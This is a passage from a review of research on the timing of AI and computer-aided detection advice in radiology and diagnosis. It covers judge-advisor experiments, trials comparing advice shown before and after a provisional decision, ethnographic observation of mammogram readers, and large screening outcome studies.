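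In the third study, students who didn't know which food they were judging first estimated its calories from five other people's answers. They then learned the food's name and could revise. They changed about 80% of their estimates and their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their average error barely changed, from 63.9 to 66.2 calories. It was still well below the average error of students who had known the food from the start, which was 78.2 calories.

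The closest equivalent in radiology would be for the radiologist to form an opinion from the software's results before opening the mammogram. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the image and the prompts together, as the less accurate students saw the food and the advice. The third study therefore supports weighing the advice before forming one's own judgment, but it does not support showing the image and the advice at the same time.

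Each student received several opinions from people who knew about as much as they did, so the student's own view deserved little more weight than anyone else's. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgment may be less useful when the judge has more expertise than the advisors. A radiologist, by contrast with the students, can often find tumours that the software misses, and usually has one software result to consider rather than six opinions.

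Radiologists in a clinic could also be more committed to their first judgment than the students in these studies were. The students answered neutral questions alone at a computer, and nobody would criticise them for changing their minds. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel therefore doubt that a wish to appear consistent explains their results, but they say it could matter when an opinion is public. A compulsory record of a radiologist's first reading would make it harder to withdraw a correct finding unnoticed, but it might also make the radiologist less willing to admit overlooking a cancer.

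### Good and bad advice about a photograph

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, directly compared the two orders in five studies. Some used photographs, so they are closer to image reading than studies that ask about dates or calories. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which 605 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, with a bonus for guesses within three years of the right answer. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others guessed from the photograph first, then saw the advice and could revise. The advice was the median guess of another group, so it was usually sensible.

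People who saw the advice first trusted it less, and their answers were less likely to be close to it. Rader and colleagues call this a "push-away" effect. A person who sees an age estimate of 40 before the photograph may start from that number, decide the face looks slightly older and answer 43. Someone who first guesses 41 independently may take the advice as confirmation and settle on 40. In another study, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

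The Association for Psychological Science also reports a larger experiment with 1,232 people, some of whom received bad advice, such as an earlier participant's guess that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw such advice before guessing stayed too close to it, while those who had already guessed were less affected. The group that guessed first was more accurate overall, but advice improved accuracy in either order.

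Rader and colleagues' results differ from those of Koehler and Beauregard, whose students trusted the advice more and stayed closer to it when they saw it first. The tasks may explain the difference. A student who has no idea when the Ming dynasty began has little reason to move away from someone else's guess, whereas a person looking at a face can find a wrinkle or a grey hair that suggests another age. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the task within one experiment, but it implies that early advice has the most influence when judges can see little evidence of their own, as might happen with a faint tumour in dense tissue.

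In the photograph study, people who guessed first followed advice that was close to their guess, which could improve it only slightly, and tended to ignore advice that was far from it. This problem is worse in second reading, because a correct prompt on a missed target always contradicts the reader's first answer. If readers treat such prompts as people in this study treated distant advice, they will reject many of the prompts that could help them most.

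### Independence and discounting

Discounting and the pull of early advice work in opposite directions, so a little of both can be better than either alone. Suppose that a judge and an advisor are equally accurate on average, with independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. Set the average squared error of each at 100. If the final estimate gives the advice a weight w, then:

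Average squared error = 100(1 − w)² + 100w²

At the ideal weight of 0.5, this is 50. At 0.3, it is 58, so a judge who discounts the advice this much still gets most of the benefit.

Suppose the advice comes first and draws the judge's "own" estimate halfway towards it. If the judge then moves 30% of the remaining distance, the advice has a total weight of 0.65, and the error is about 55. Early advice has slightly improved the result by offsetting the judge's tendency to discount advice, a possibility that Koehler and Beauregard raise. But if the judge knows that averaging is best and averages the altered estimate with the advice, the advice has a total weight of 0.75, and the error is about 63. People need a truly independent first estimate for averaging to work.

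The order matters much more if the advice is poor. If the advisor's average squared error is 400 instead of 100, a weight of 0.3 gives the judge an error of 85, still better than with no advice. A total weight of 0.65 raises the error to about 181. In this example, answering first increases the error very little when the advice is good and prevents a large increase when it is bad. This fits the results of the photograph experiment and Kunar's comparison of early and late prompts.

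A judge can also record an independent view first and then use advice better. *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion* (2012) tested a method in which people gave an initial opinion, then used the advice to estimate as if they were someone else. The researchers concluded that this was a practical and effective way to reduce bias towards one's own opinion. Another method is to combine opinion and advice by a fixed rule instead of letting the judge weigh them. The simple average was more accurate than the students in all three calorie studies. Samulski and colleagues applied the same idea to mammograms, using fixed weights to combine readers' scores with the software's.

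Thinking independently first has another drawback when the advisor is a person. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their opinion when they ask for advice, which can bias the advisor's answer towards that opinion. Detection software that analyses only the image can't be influenced in this way, but the second person in double reading can be if they know what the first person concluded.

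Discounting advice may be less irrational than it appears in laboratory results. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits from settings where trusting too much can be harmful, and that these habits may be sensible even if they lose people money in an experiment. In a clinic, a reader may have equally good reason to discount software that has often given false prompts.

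### What these tasks leave out

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) reports that judge-advisor experiments mostly use numerical estimates because researchers can then measure the influence of advice on a continuous scale. This makes the experiments a poor model of detection, because locations on an image can't sensibly be averaged as numbers can. Two wrong estimates of a date may lie on either side of the truth, in which case averaging them helps. But if a radiologist suspects one spot on a mammogram and the software marks another, the point halfway between them may be healthy tissue.

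A few experiments use images, but the judges do not have to find a hidden target. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, people estimated the number of coins in pictures of jars, then saw the pictures again with their first estimate and some advice. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* used a visual task with dots, which the researchers adjusted so that about 71% of first answers were correct. Mistakes in these tasks come from misjudging what is visible, so they resemble radiologists' decision errors much more than search errors.

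*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites a study that made advice available at various points and found that the advice affected how people formed a judgment more than how they looked for information. Forecasting studies cannot show whether this holds for images, because a bright mark attracts the eye in a way that a number in a forecast does not.

Most of these experiments also have no equivalent of a missing prompt. The advisor always gives an answer, whereas detection software often marks nothing, and the reader must decide what that means. The experiments don't reproduce the low prevalence of cancer in screening. Participants always have something to estimate, such as the date of a historical event or the calories in a food, but few screening mammograms contain a cancer. Researchers score overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, while in screening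 a miss may be far worse than a false alarm.

A judge who receives someone's guess at a date usually can't check it, but a reader who receives a prompt can look at the marked spot again. If the reader overlooked a tumour there, the second look may reveal its shape and edges, which is much stronger evidence than the software's opinion alone. Readers who never noticed the target may therefore resist a late prompt less than judges in these experiments resist late advice. If the reader has already examined the spot and dismissed it, a second look may reveal nothing new, and the reader, like the judge, must choose between their own opinion and the one they were given.

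## Experiments with AI advice shown before or after a provisional decision

The judge-advisor experiments suggest that people who answer before seeing advice are less influenced by it, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. Other experiments have tested whether this also happens when radiologists or other physicians get advice from AI. In most of these, participants judge what an image or case shows, so the results are more relevant to decision errors than to search errors.

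*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Designers often recommend making people decide before they see the AI's answer, to reduce over-reliance. But a fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself show that people use the advice better, because someone who ignored the AI completely would never over-rely on it.

For a yes-or-no question, let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let c be the share of correct advice that the person's final answer matches, and w the share of wrong advice that it matches:

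Accuracy = q c + (1 − q)(1 − w)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a person agrees with 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. The person's accuracy is 78%. If deciding before seeing the advice lowers both rates of agreement by five percentage points, over-reliance falls but accuracy drops to 74%, because correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice. An equal drop in both rates lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. When the AI is right 90% of the time, deciding first improves accuracy only if agreement with wrong advice falls by more than nine times as much as agreement with correct advice.

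### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the AI's results and could revise. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above.

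Between 10 and 13 radiologists had already labelled each X-ray, and the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. The researchers favoured X-rays on which these radiologists disagreed. Even so, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (7%) were present.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who gave a provisional answer before seeing them. The difference was clearer for findings that the AI flagged, which the first group reported 71% of the time and the second group 65%. When the AI did not flag a finding, the first group reported it 7% of the time and the second group 8%, which was not a significant difference.

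The AI is almost equally confident about findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, so comparing how often radiologists reported them is another way to measure a flag's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI results from the start reported findings just above the threshold an estimated 24 percentage points more often than findings just below it. Among those who answered first, the gap was 11 points. Some of that 11-point gap probably reflects differences between the findings themselves, since these radiologists gave their first answers before seeing any flags and rarely changed them.

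Readers revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. Even when the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time. In 47 of the revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. Rules for second reading with CAD are meant to prevent such withdrawals.

Recording a first answer may discourage people from changing it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) also asked workers to choose before seeing the AI's recommendation. It points out that this order lets researchers measure the AI's influence and makes workers aware that someone is tracking when they adopt its recommendations. A professional who does not want to seem dependent on software might then stand by a doubtful answer.

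Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often radiologists agreed with correct and wrong AI results, using the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least. Radiologists who answered first agreed with 94% of the correct results and 34% of the wrong ones, compared with 96% and 38% for those who saw the AI results before answering. If these rates stayed the same, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time, and across all findings it was right 94% of the time. The standard errors range from one to four percentage points, so chance could explain much of either difference.

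Overall accuracy was 91% with early results and 90% with late ones, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy is a crude measure because a radiologist who called every finding absent would have scored 93%. Radiologists missed 16% of real findings with early results and 17% with late ones, and their false-positive rates were 8% and 9%. The AI alone missed 18% and had a false-positive rate of 6%, so its main advantage over the radiologists was fewer false positives.

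Early flags had little effect on how often radiologists reported critical findings, which needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they saw the flags early and 65% when they saw them late. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists took more care over the critical findings, but the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the main results.

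### Disagreement as a reason to ask a colleague

Disagreeing with the AI could be useful even if radiologists don't change their answer, because it could prompt them to consult someone else. Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists to mark any finding for which they would want a colleague's opinion. Both groups marked about 1% of findings, but in different circumstances.

When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its results from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When radiologists and the AI agreed that a finding was present, those who had seen the results from the start wanted a second opinion less often, 1% of the time compared with 3%. Seeing the AI's results from the start therefore seems to have made radiologists less sure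 when the AI disagreed and more sure when it agreed.

This could offset some of the harm from early advice, if colleagues catch errors the radiologist would otherwise have made. It is less helpful when the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake, because their agreement discourages a check. The evidence is also thin, because the standard errors for the critical findings were six and seven points, some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, and nobody actually consulted a colleague.

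### Forcing people to think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people stop and think about advice. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Two other designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. A sixth condition had no AI.

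The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without it, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with a design that forced them to think. The forcing design recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

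Over all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with a forcing design. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that success on the meals where it was right fell from about 72% with immediate advice to 67% with a forcing design. The table shows these results alongside those for the veterinary radiologists.

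| Result | Advice from the start | Decide first or other forcing design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fogliato and colleagues: matched correct advice | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: matched wrong advice | 38% | 34% |
| Buçinca and colleagues: right ingredient when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Buçinca and colleagues: followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people resisted wrong advice far more and lost only a little of the benefit of correct advice. The average gain was still very small, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if people also chose the best replacement, the overall score was 35% with immediate advice and 33% with forcing. Neither this difference nor the average gain was significant.

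It is also unclear how much of the effect came from deciding first. The main results pool all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button may have had much the same effect as deciding first.

The forcing designs that gave this protection were less pleasant to use. People rated their complexity at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. Ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower. Across the designs, people tended to resist wrong advice best with the ones they trusted and liked least.

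The effects of the forcing designs also depended on how much people enjoy mental effort, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high improved from 2% to 11% correct on the complete task, but they also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. Those who scored low improved from 3% to 6%, which was not significant, and did not rate the designs differently.

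The veterinary radiologists reacted in a similar way. Those who answered first found the AI useful for 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference was not significant. They also rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2. But the two groups spent almost the same time on each X-ray, averaging 189 and 191 seconds. Radiologists might therefore complain that having to answer first slows them down, even if it does not.

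### Where early advice led to better diagnoses

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) found in two experiments that participants were more accurate when AI advice came early (*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*). In the first, 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They saw the AI's diagnosis immediately for half of the scans and after making a provisional diagnosis for the other half. Half of the scans in each group also came with a map of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

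The second experiment used electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomly divided 44 readers between the two orders and gave them 20 ECGs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses. The unaided figures come from the provisional diagnoses, and the ECG figures are for advice without an explanation.

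| Readers and type of advice | Unaided | Advice after first diagnosis | Advice from the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI, less expert, no map | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, more expert, no map | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee MRI, less expert, map | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, more expert, map | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

Early advice was significantly better in both experiments, but in the MRI experiment the whole advantage came from scans with a map. Without a map, late advice did as well or slightly better. A map shown after a first diagnosis seems to have misled radiologists, who became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. It is less clear why the same map did no harm when shown at the start.

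The ECG result is much larger and harder to explain. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 ECGs, while readers with early advice averaged more than 16. They did not simply copy the AI, because even if they accepted all 14 correct answers, they must also have diagnosed at least 40% of the other six ECGs correctly despite wrong advice. Experts who answered before seeing the advice averaged fewer than 14 correct, so they would have done better by adopting all the AI's answers.

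Cabitza and colleagues suggest that readers who had already committed to a diagnosis resisted correct advice, as people tend to do with human advisors. However, they did not report how often the early-advice group accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, so the two effects cannot be separated. That group also gave no unaided diagnoses, so nobody can check whether its members were already better at reading ECGs.

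The order mattered less in a more recent trial with a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In one, physicians entered the case into a version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. In the other, they first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model both the case and their answer, and could revise.

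Physicians scored 75% before using the model, 82% after receiving its advice as a second opinion and 85% after receiving it as a first opinion. The difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of the second opinion to 8 in favour of the first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher (interval about 1 to 16). That group also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), although this difference could be due to chance.

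The model alone scored about 87%, so physicians were usually right to rely on it, and the trial tested whether they accepted good advice much more than whether they rejected bad advice. Consulting the model after a provisional decision raised physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12.

The physician's answer also influenced the model, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it answered first. The late advice may therefore have been less useful because it was less independent rather than because it was late. Giving the model only the case would prevent this influence.

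In an experiment reported in *It Depends on the Timing*, teams developing a new product also made better decisions when a chatbot shared important information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second.

### Where late advice led to better diagnoses

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the best evidence that deciding first can improve judgment. In its experiment, physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some received AI advice with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Physicians who received the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received none were the least.

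Physicians who diagnosed first were better at distinguishing correct from wrong advice. They also gained more from high-quality advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, a kind of advice that people in other experiments tend to reject. A general fall in reliance on the AI therefore does not fully explain the improvement. The researchers attribute it to physicians using the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasoning.

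The physicians may have responded differently from the veterinary radiologists partly because they saw the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists received only a flag and a confidence level. A physician can check an argument against the first diagnosis, but a bare flag gives little reason to reopen a finished reading. However, the maps in the knee MRI experiment were also meant to explain the AI's answer, and they made late advice worse. Thinking aloud may also have led the physicians to consider late advice more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

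Physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* used good advice more when it came after a provisional decision, so deciding first does not always reduce reliance on AI. Nor does it reliably prevent errors from wrong advice. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, for instance, radiologists followed wrong AI ratings almost as often when the ratings came after a first judgment as when they came before one.

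Another possible reason for deciding first is to preserve people's ability to work without AI. Early advice did better in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments, but they still recommend that hospitals occasionally have readers decide first, so that hospitals can notice if readers' unaided skills decline. This practice may or may not also prevent such a decline.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) provides some evidence against that hope. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to three ways of practising on health claims, two of them with AI. One AI group saw the AI's answer first, and the other saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group. Its odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower, although this could be chance (p = 0.052). The AI had always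 been right during practice, so people had no opportunity to learn to catch its errors.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

Even a perfectly timed prediction helps little if the reader combines it badly with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave the probability of each disease, and the researchers compared every answer with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

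The researchers used three versions of the experiment. In one, radiologists saw different patients with each of the four sets of information. In another, they judged the same patients with all four sets, at least two weeks apart. In the third, they judged each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers found no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality, but they designed the experiment to compare kinds of information rather than to compare early with late advice.

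The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. This helped when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made their diagnoses worse when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses.

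An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with more information, because they could ignore useless information. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the radiologists' results to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

The second mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, which is odds of one to one. Taken alone, the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by four. If it is based on something the radiologist has not considered, the correct new estimate is 80%. A radiologist who underweights the AI might only double the odds and arrive at 67%, which is too low but still better than 50%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone cannot make AI assistance harmful.

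Now suppose the AI responded to the same shadow that made the radiologist suspect pneumonia. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will still move to 67%, becoming less accurate because of the AI. Teaching this radiologist to give the prediction its full weight would increase the error by raising the estimate to 80%.

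Requiring a radiologist to make a first judgment would give them a clear starting point, but it would not show them how much of the AI's prediction repeats what they have already seen. To judge that, they would need to know which features influenced the AI, or have experience of the cases in which they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

### Giving some cases to the AI and others to people

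Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether a radiologist alone, the AI alone or a radiologist with the AI should diagnose it. They weighed diagnostic quality against the cost of the radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

The experimental results suggest why. Radiologists benefited from the AI when it was very confident, but in those cases the AI might do nearly as well alone, without taking their time. When the AI was unsure, its prediction made their diagnoses worse, so hiding the prediction was better. This recommendation depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the information. Without those mistakes, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist with the AI.

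Dividing the cases this way has the same weakness as rule-out. It also means that nobody uses the clinical history in the cases that only the AI diagnoses, although that history improved the radiologists' work. The calculation treats the agreement of five experts as the truth, so if the experts and the AI missed the same disease, the AI's answer would count as correct.

A milder approach keeps a person in charge of every case and hides only the predictions likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who judged three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw every prediction. The other saw only the accurate ones, and in the remaining cases saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Hiding the wrong predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians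 may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as readers of mammograms seem to do when there are no prompts.

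## Observation of practice: whether readers keep the prescribed order

Second reading in a clinic depends largely on the reader's own discipline, whereas researchers in a laboratory can hold back the prompts until the reader has finished searching. Researchers have watched and timed readers to learn what they actually do, and have compared results with and without CAD in several hundred thousand American women.

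### What observers saw

Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter, Roger Slack and colleagues used ethnography, a social science method of watching people at work and asking them to explain what they are doing. Their early studies tested PROMAM, a British system that printed its prompts on a sheet of paper. *Prompting in practice* (Hartswood, Procter and Williams, 1998) describes five radiologists at a Scottish screening centre who read 2,002 old cases, 102 of them with cancer. For each case, one radiologist read with prompts and another without. Those with prompts had to examine the films, then look at the sheet, and only then record a decision.

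In training, the researchers told the radiologists to treat a prompt only as a reason to look at a spot and to judge the spot from the film alone, but the radiologists did not always do so. In 11 of 16 interviews after sessions with prompts, they said the prompts had affected at least one recall decision, either by showing them something they had overlooked or by settling a doubt about something they had already seen. One radiologist described recalling an undecided case because the software had marked it. The same radiologist found the absence of a prompt reassuring, though perhaps "falsely reassuring sometimes".

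The recall decisions suggest that this reassurance had an effect. Radiologists with prompts made 69 recalls that the other reader of the same case did not make, while those without prompts made 96. The software had marked the suspicious feature in a similar number of these recalls in each group, 35 with prompts and 31 without, but radiologists with prompts made only 34 recalls for unmarked features, compared with 65. The comparison is rough because different radiologists read each case and the researchers used different methods in the two groups to decide which features the software had marked.

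The radiologists also found ways to spend less time on false prompts. These were common, with at least one false prompt for a mass on 66% of cases. Some radiologists learned to dismiss prompts from their shape or position on the sheet, without going back to the film. One worried that a real tumour might appear near the edge of the film, where the software was "crying wolf at that point all the time". If a reader dismisses a correct prompt this way, even an excellent first reading doesn't help, because the reader never takes the second look the prompt was meant to trigger.

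In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues report about a month of further observation, during the British trial of the ImageChecker and in everyday screening. They filmed readers thinking aloud. The readers wanted to know why the software had marked a spot, and often worked out an explanation, such as overlapping shadows that looked like a mass. Over time, the readers formed a set of beliefs about what the software would and would not mark, which the researchers call a "biography" of the software.

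These readers, too, used prompts to find features and also to decide whether they were suspicious, a use the developers had not intended. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but decided she would probably recall the woman. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers do this when the image is ambiguous and they will use any evidence available.

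### Whether readers looked early

The observers describe readers using the prompts for the wrong purpose, but they don't describe readers looking at them too soon. Some of the PROMAM radiologists' comments suggest that they looked at the films before the prompts. They often guessed which features the software would mark, and one said she was right about half the time. If a prompt appeared where they expected it, they could dismiss it at once because they had already judged that spot.

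This observation is weak evidence that readers kept the order every time. The prompt sheet lay within reach, observers could easily miss a glance at it, and people may follow instructions more closely when researchers are in the room. The PROMAM radiologists also did not record a decision before they saw the prompts, so nobody can check whether each of them had reached one.

Double reading provides a clearer example of someone looking early, although the reader looked at a person's decisions instead of a machine's. For *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (1999) spent two months at one British screening centre and a week at each of five others. One centre recorded the first reader's decisions on the back of a slip, where the second reader did not have to see them, but the researchers watched a second reader check them before reading the mammograms. Double reading there served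 mainly to train new readers, so the second reader may have had a good reason to look.

Elsewhere, readers knew that an early look could bias them and tried to avoid it. One said she tried not to look at the first reader's comments. Another, when reading second, filled in the forms after every three or four cases instead of seven or eight, so that she would have fewer films to go back to if the first reader had noted something. Only one of the six centres hid the first reader's decision completely, using an electronic system. These habits suggest that even conscientious readers find it hard to judge independently when they can see someone else's answer.

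Much less is known about American radiologists. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys of 400 mammography sites, which found that just over 90% used CAD for screening in 2007, 2011 and 2016. Those figures don't show how many radiologists finish reading before they switch the software on. FDA staff noted in 2008 that users of chest CAD differed in whether they did this, but no count exists of how many radiologists comply with the second-reader label in mammography.

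### How long the second look takes

Tchou and colleagues (2010) timed American radiologists in practice. According to Schwartz and colleagues, an observer recorded how long each radiologist took to read a digital mammogram without CAD, and then how much longer they took to deal with the CAD results. Dealing with the results added 19% to the reading time. This was almost the same number of extra seconds as in a British study by Khoo and colleagues, where readers took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 with it. If the American radiologists took an extra 20 seconds, they would have spent about 105 seconds on the first reading.

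These radiologists kept the prescribed order, but an observer was timing each stage. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the observer may have made them self-conscious and that the study added a step to their normal work. The study shows that a full first reading is practical, but it doesn't show whether radiologists do one when unobserved.

Schwartz's team avoided this problem by using existing records. They measured the time between consecutive signed reports for 1,832 mammograms read by ten radiologists at weekends, when interruptions were rarer. After adjusting for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion, they found that each additional mark lengthened the reading by about 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.9%), or about five seconds for a two-minute reading.

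The researchers had expected radiologists to disregard the marks when there were many, but found no sign of this. Some of the extra time may have been spent on features that were hard to judge with or without a mark. Report times also cannot show when a radiologist turned on the marks, because one who did so immediately, against the manufacturer's instructions, could take the same total time as one who waited.

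Radiologists seldom find an additional cancer on the second look, mainly because cancers are rare. *Screening mammograms* (2006) reports a study of 21,349 American mammograms in which radiologists recorded one decision before seeing the CAD results and another afterwards. They found 105 cancers on the first reading and eight more after seeing the prompts, an increase of 7.6%. If each second look took 20 seconds, the radiologists spent about 15 hours on second looks for each additional cancer they found.

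The software marked 86 of the 113 cancers. These must have included the eight that radiologists found only with its help, so it marked 78 of the 105 they had already found in the first reading and left 27 unmarked. If radiologists had looked at the prompts first and missed eight of those 27 as a result, they would have found no more cancers than they did without the software.

### American results under the second-reader label

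The largest studies of practice come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links American mammogram records to cancer registries. Its researchers first examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. All seven used the ImageChecker, which the FDA had approved only for second reading. Radiologists read 31,186 of the mammograms after their facility introduced CAD.

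A later analysis covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. In total, 271 radiologists read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without it. In both analyses, a cancer counted as missed if the radiologist did not recall the woman and she was diagnosed within about a year. The figures for 1998–2002 come from the seven facilities that introduced CAD.

| Measure | 1998–2002, before / after CAD | 2003–2009, without / with CAD |
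|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% / 84.0% | 87.3% / 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% / 87.2% | 91.4% / 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% / 13.2% | 9.1% / 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 / 4.20 | 4.1 / 4.1 |

In the earlier period, radiologists recalled many more women after CAD was introduced, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The increase in sensitivity was not statistically significant, since only 156 women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls for each additional cancer found. That is close to the 162 false alarms that American radiologists appear to accept to find one more cancer, according to the estimate used by Fan and colleagues. But some of the additional cancers may have been ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

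Neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly in the later period. The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. The researchers advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the overall rate of about five per 1,000.

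*Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2008) describes a more encouraging American review of nearly a quarter of a million mammograms. CAD raised both sensitivity and the recall rate compared with one person reading alone. It was also more sensitive than double reading, with fewer recalls. According to the article, radiologists blamed misuse of CAD for high recall rates in practice.

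### One reader with CAD against two readers

A British trial gave a more favourable result. Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Of every 30 women, 28 had both, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same mammograms, which is much more precise than comparing different women.

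In this group, the two methods together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 and a single reader with CAD found 198. Recall rates were 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for a single reader with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, the comparison included 28,204 women, so the single reader with CAD recalled about 140 more.

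The two methods found similar numbers of cancers, but not always the same ones. Both methods found 170 of the cancers, only double reading found another 29, and only single reading with CAD found another 28. CAD therefore did not simply find the cancers that a second reader would have found. Some of these differences would arise even between two unaided readers, because people sometimes judge the same mammogram differently.

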